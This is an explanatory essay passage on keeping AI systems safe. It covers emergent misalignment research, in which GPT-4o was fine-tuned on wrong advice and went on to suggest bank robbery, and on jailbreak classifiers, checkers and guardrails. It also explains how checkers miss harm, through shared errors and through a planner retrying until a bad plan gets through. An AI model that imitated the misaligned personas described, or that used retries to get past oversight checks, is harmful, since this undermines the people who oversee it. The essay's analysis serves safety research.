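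An AI whose goal is human happiness might consider putting everyone on a dopamine drip. In the logical design, one bad definition of happiness may be enough for the AI to approve the plan. In the swarm design, the plan would also have to fit what the system has learned about consent, what people say they want, and how they use the word "happy", among other things. No single constraint decides the outcome, so an error in one should do little damage.

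Loosemore also argues that the logical AI is incoherent, because an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet in the stories it treats its conclusions as beyond doubt. He expects such an AI to notice the conflict and redesign itself as a swarm system.

A reader of the longer essay objected that an AI programmed to maximise B001, its coded definition of benevolence, has no reason to switch to B002 when it learns that people meant B002. This objection seems right, because an AI can doubt all its beliefs about the world and still have B001 as its goal. It could be mistaken about the goal only if the goal refers to something outside the code, such as what the programmers meant.

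The case for weak constraints doesn't depend on this claim about incoherence, but it rests on thin evidence. Loosemore points out that there are about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people, and no logical AI with human-level ability. This is some evidence about which design can produce intelligence, but much weaker evidence about safety, because people do a great deal of harm, sometimes while believing they are doing good.

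There is also a statistical objection. Suppose that 11 constraints vote on whether an action is acceptable, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least six are wrong is

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) of C(11, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ

which is about 0.03%. Now suppose that each is still wrong in 10% of cases, but that in 5% of all cases a common cause makes every constraint wrong together. The majority is then wrong at least 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often. Adding more constraints of the same kind would not bring this figure below 5%. So the safety of the swarm design depends largely on whether its errors are correlated.

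### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Today's neural networks are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical AI. They spread what they have learned over billions of weights and contain no explicitly stated goal. Even so, a small amount of bad training can make many of their behaviours go wrong together.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

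*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever gives them.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a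 Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

The researchers also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without showing it any examples, and this too led to misalignment in many of the fields. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written answers. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

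To look for such a representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal state down into separate features:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates that had become more active.
2. They added each candidate to the internal state of the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became.
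3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely to give wrong advice, so training on wrong advice strengthens the features associated with them. These characters also behave badly in other ways, and the model picks up that behavior too.

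Later research broadly supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) raised misalignment in open models to as much as 62% by adding a single feature. It then searched a million web documents for text related to the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The spread is uneven, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal state on each test question before fine-tuning, so what a model learned earlier affects where the bad behaviour appears. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice. Afterwards, over 40% of its answers were misaligned. Misaligned answers were most common on questions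 about safety and harm, but also appeared on questions about everyday relationships.

A network that goes from giving bad car advice to suggesting bank robbery has transferred something between domains, which critics say networks do poorly. But this looks more like transfer by resemblance than structure mapping, since the answers are similar in character but don't share a system of matching relations. The results also count against Loosemore's argument, because one shared feature moved many behaviours in the same direction.

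They don't show that such failures are inevitable. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment until bad data made up 25% of the training set for health advice and 75% for code. They also reversed misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

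The rates are not directly comparable across studies, because researchers use different criteria for misalignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one common procedure, in which GPT-4o scores answers to 56 questions. The researchers discard incoherent answers, count refusals as fully aligned and call an answer misaligned if it scores below 30. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter standard, under which a wish for more power doesn't count as misaligned unless it is malicious. "Misaligned" is a vague concept, and in these studies a neural network judges most of the borderline cases.

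### Dividing up the work

Modular safety proposals differ in what they separate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler suggests separating tasks, so that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each with a bounded job and limited time and resources, instead of one agent with broad goals. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another might simulate the loads and a third might estimate the cost. People would then choose among the designs. If the design service had a faulty concept of "safe", the immediate result would be a bad design, which the simulation service or an engineer could reject.

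Separating components limits the damage from a wrong concept but doesn't correct it. The protection also depends on what the services are built from. The GPT-4o model in the OpenAI experiment was trained in one narrow field, but its behaviour changed far outside that field. A service with a bounded task therefore needs bounded outputs too. A service that can return only a drawing, for example, can't return advice to rob a bank, whatever its internal features.

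*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides a single agent into separate modules. A perception module estimates the current situation, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the consequences, and a cost module scores them. The actor then revises the sequence to reduce the predicted cost before the agent acts. Part of the cost module cannot change through learning. LeCun has since described safety rules of this kind as guardrail objectives.

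Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past a playground, with a task penalty of 2, or a longer route, with a task penalty of 5. The guardrail adds 50 for endangering a child. The short route then has a total penalty of 52, so the robot takes the long one. But if the guardrail doesn't recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, the short route's penalty stays at 2, and the robot takes it. Planning can make such mistakes more frequent than they are in random tests, because a search for low-penalty plans favours plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

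Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that nobody knows how to write the fixed cost function in LeCun's design so that it would reliably make a powerful AI act in people's interests. Keeping the function fixed prevents the rest of the system from weakening this safeguard, but also preserves any mistake it started with, as in Hibbard's proposal.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to separate judgment from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own and answers questions with probabilities. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

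The proposal addresses the problem that many concepts fit the same examples. The Scientist AI is supposed to keep all the plausible explanations and weigh them, rather than commit to one. Suppose two concepts of harm fit everything it has learned. A new action is harmless under the narrower concept, which has a weight of 90%, but harmful under the broader one, which has a weight of 10%. A checker that used only the likelier concept would allow the action. A checker that averaged over both would calculate a 10% probability of harm and block the action if the threshold were 1%.

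This works for the smiling-faces example only if the intended concept is among the candidates and has enough weight. A low threshold would also block many actions that are merely unusual. Since nobody can compute the average over all possible concepts, a neural network would have to approximate it, which would introduce further errors.

Classifiers around a deployed chatbot are less ambitious, but they have been built and tested. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic started with written lists of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical weapons and similar dangers. They used a language model to generate many examples from these lists, then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the chatbot's answers. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the chatbot's safety training, 86% succeeded without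 the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation to run.

This is a large improvement, and the number of wrongful refusals was low. But the classifiers had a much easier task than recognising harm in general, because people had already chosen the subjects and written down what counted as harmful. The test also used known types of attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers would recognise a danger nobody had listed.

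### When the checker shares the mistake

A safeguard against "harm" relies on the same vague concept as the system it checks, so how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a system takes a million actions and 1% of them are bad. If a checker misses 5% of those 10,000 bad actions, 500 get through, or 0.05% of all actions.

That calculation assumes that the 5% also holds for the bad actions this particular system takes. But a system that tries to avoid harm will mostly do harm in cases that it doesn't recognise as harmful. If the checker learned its concept from similar data, it may fail to recognise them too. Let s be the share of bad actions that come from a misconception common to both, and suppose that the checker misses all of these and 5% of the rest. It then misses

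s + (1 − s) × 0.05

of the bad actions. If s is 58%, the result is about 60%. Now 6,000 bad actions get through, or 0.6% of all actions, 12 times as many as before.

A second checker helps enormously in one case and hardly at all in the other:

| Safeguard | Bad actions missed | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, no shared misconceptions | 5% | 500 |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 0.25% | 25 |
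| One checker, shared misconceptions | 60% | 6,000 |
| Two checkers, same shared misconceptions | 58% | 5,800 |

These numbers are illustrative, but there is evidence that different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The match with the 60% in the example is a coincidence, since agreement on exam questions is not the rate at which a checker misses harm. Still, the finding suggests that using a checker from another company won't make its errors independent.

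A checker that looks reliable can also let a bad plan through if the planner keeps trying. If the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each bad plan, a planner that proposes 20 bad plans has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. The checker therefore needs to be combined with a limit on retries or a person who reviews the rejected plans.

Because most actions are harmless, making the checker stricter can cause many false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the 990,000 good actions, that is 9,900 false alarms, slightly more than the 9,500 bad actions it catches at best. Reviewers would find that more than half of the blocked actions are fine, and might start to approve blocked actions without much thought.

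The designer therefore needs to make the errors less alike, and giving the checker different information is a promising way to do that. Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which GPT-4o's answers showed no measurable misalignment. A monitor that reads this feature could catch a change that a judge that sees only the answers would miss. In their experiments, the feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had picked it because it tracked a kind of misalignment they already knew about, and an unfamiliar kind might involve other features.

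### Rules that leave nothing to interpret

A proof checker doesn't have this difficulty. In a formal proof, each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program can test every step the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician or an unreliable neural network. The network may have learned the wrong criteria for a valid proof, but that error can't affect the checker, because the checker doesn't learn its rules from examples.

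The guarantee covers only what the specification states. Engineers could prove that a hospital pump's software never delivers more than 5 millilitres of a drug per hour, provided their model of the pump is accurate. But they want the pump not to harm the patient, and 5 millilitres may be too much for a small child. Someone has to turn the vague concept of harm into exact limits, and a proof can't show that they chose the right ones.

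Exact limits are still very useful. A spending cap, a list of permitted websites or a rule that only a person can send the final email will stop some harmful actions without anything having to judge what is harmful. Such limits give the modular design an advantage that doesn't depend on better concepts. But they also stop some useful actions, and the more freedom a system needs to do its job, the less they can rule out.

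### Giving machines human concepts

The remaining option is to improve the concepts themselves. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky cofounded, wrote a 2015 paper on this called *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. Sotala assumes that an autonomous AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being and rights, which have no explicit formal definition. He reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, an AI that used similar mechanisms might form similar concepts and extend them to new cases much as people do.

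For smiling faces, this would mean deliberately choosing an inductive bias so that, among the many divisions that fit the training examples, the AI learns one that a human learner would prefer. Gärdenfors's convex regions around prototypes are one candidate, but if only shape matters, a molecular smiley face is very close to a human smile.

Sotala himself lists several obstacles. Human thought depends on having a body, some of its features are leftovers from evolution, and people settle many concepts by talking and arguing with one another. Researchers also need a way to compare an AI's concepts with a person's. This is hard because, as the studies of robins and penguins show, a network's categories can largely match people's while its typicality ratings do not. A safeguard could then match people's judgments on every clear case of harm and still differ on the unfamiliar ones.
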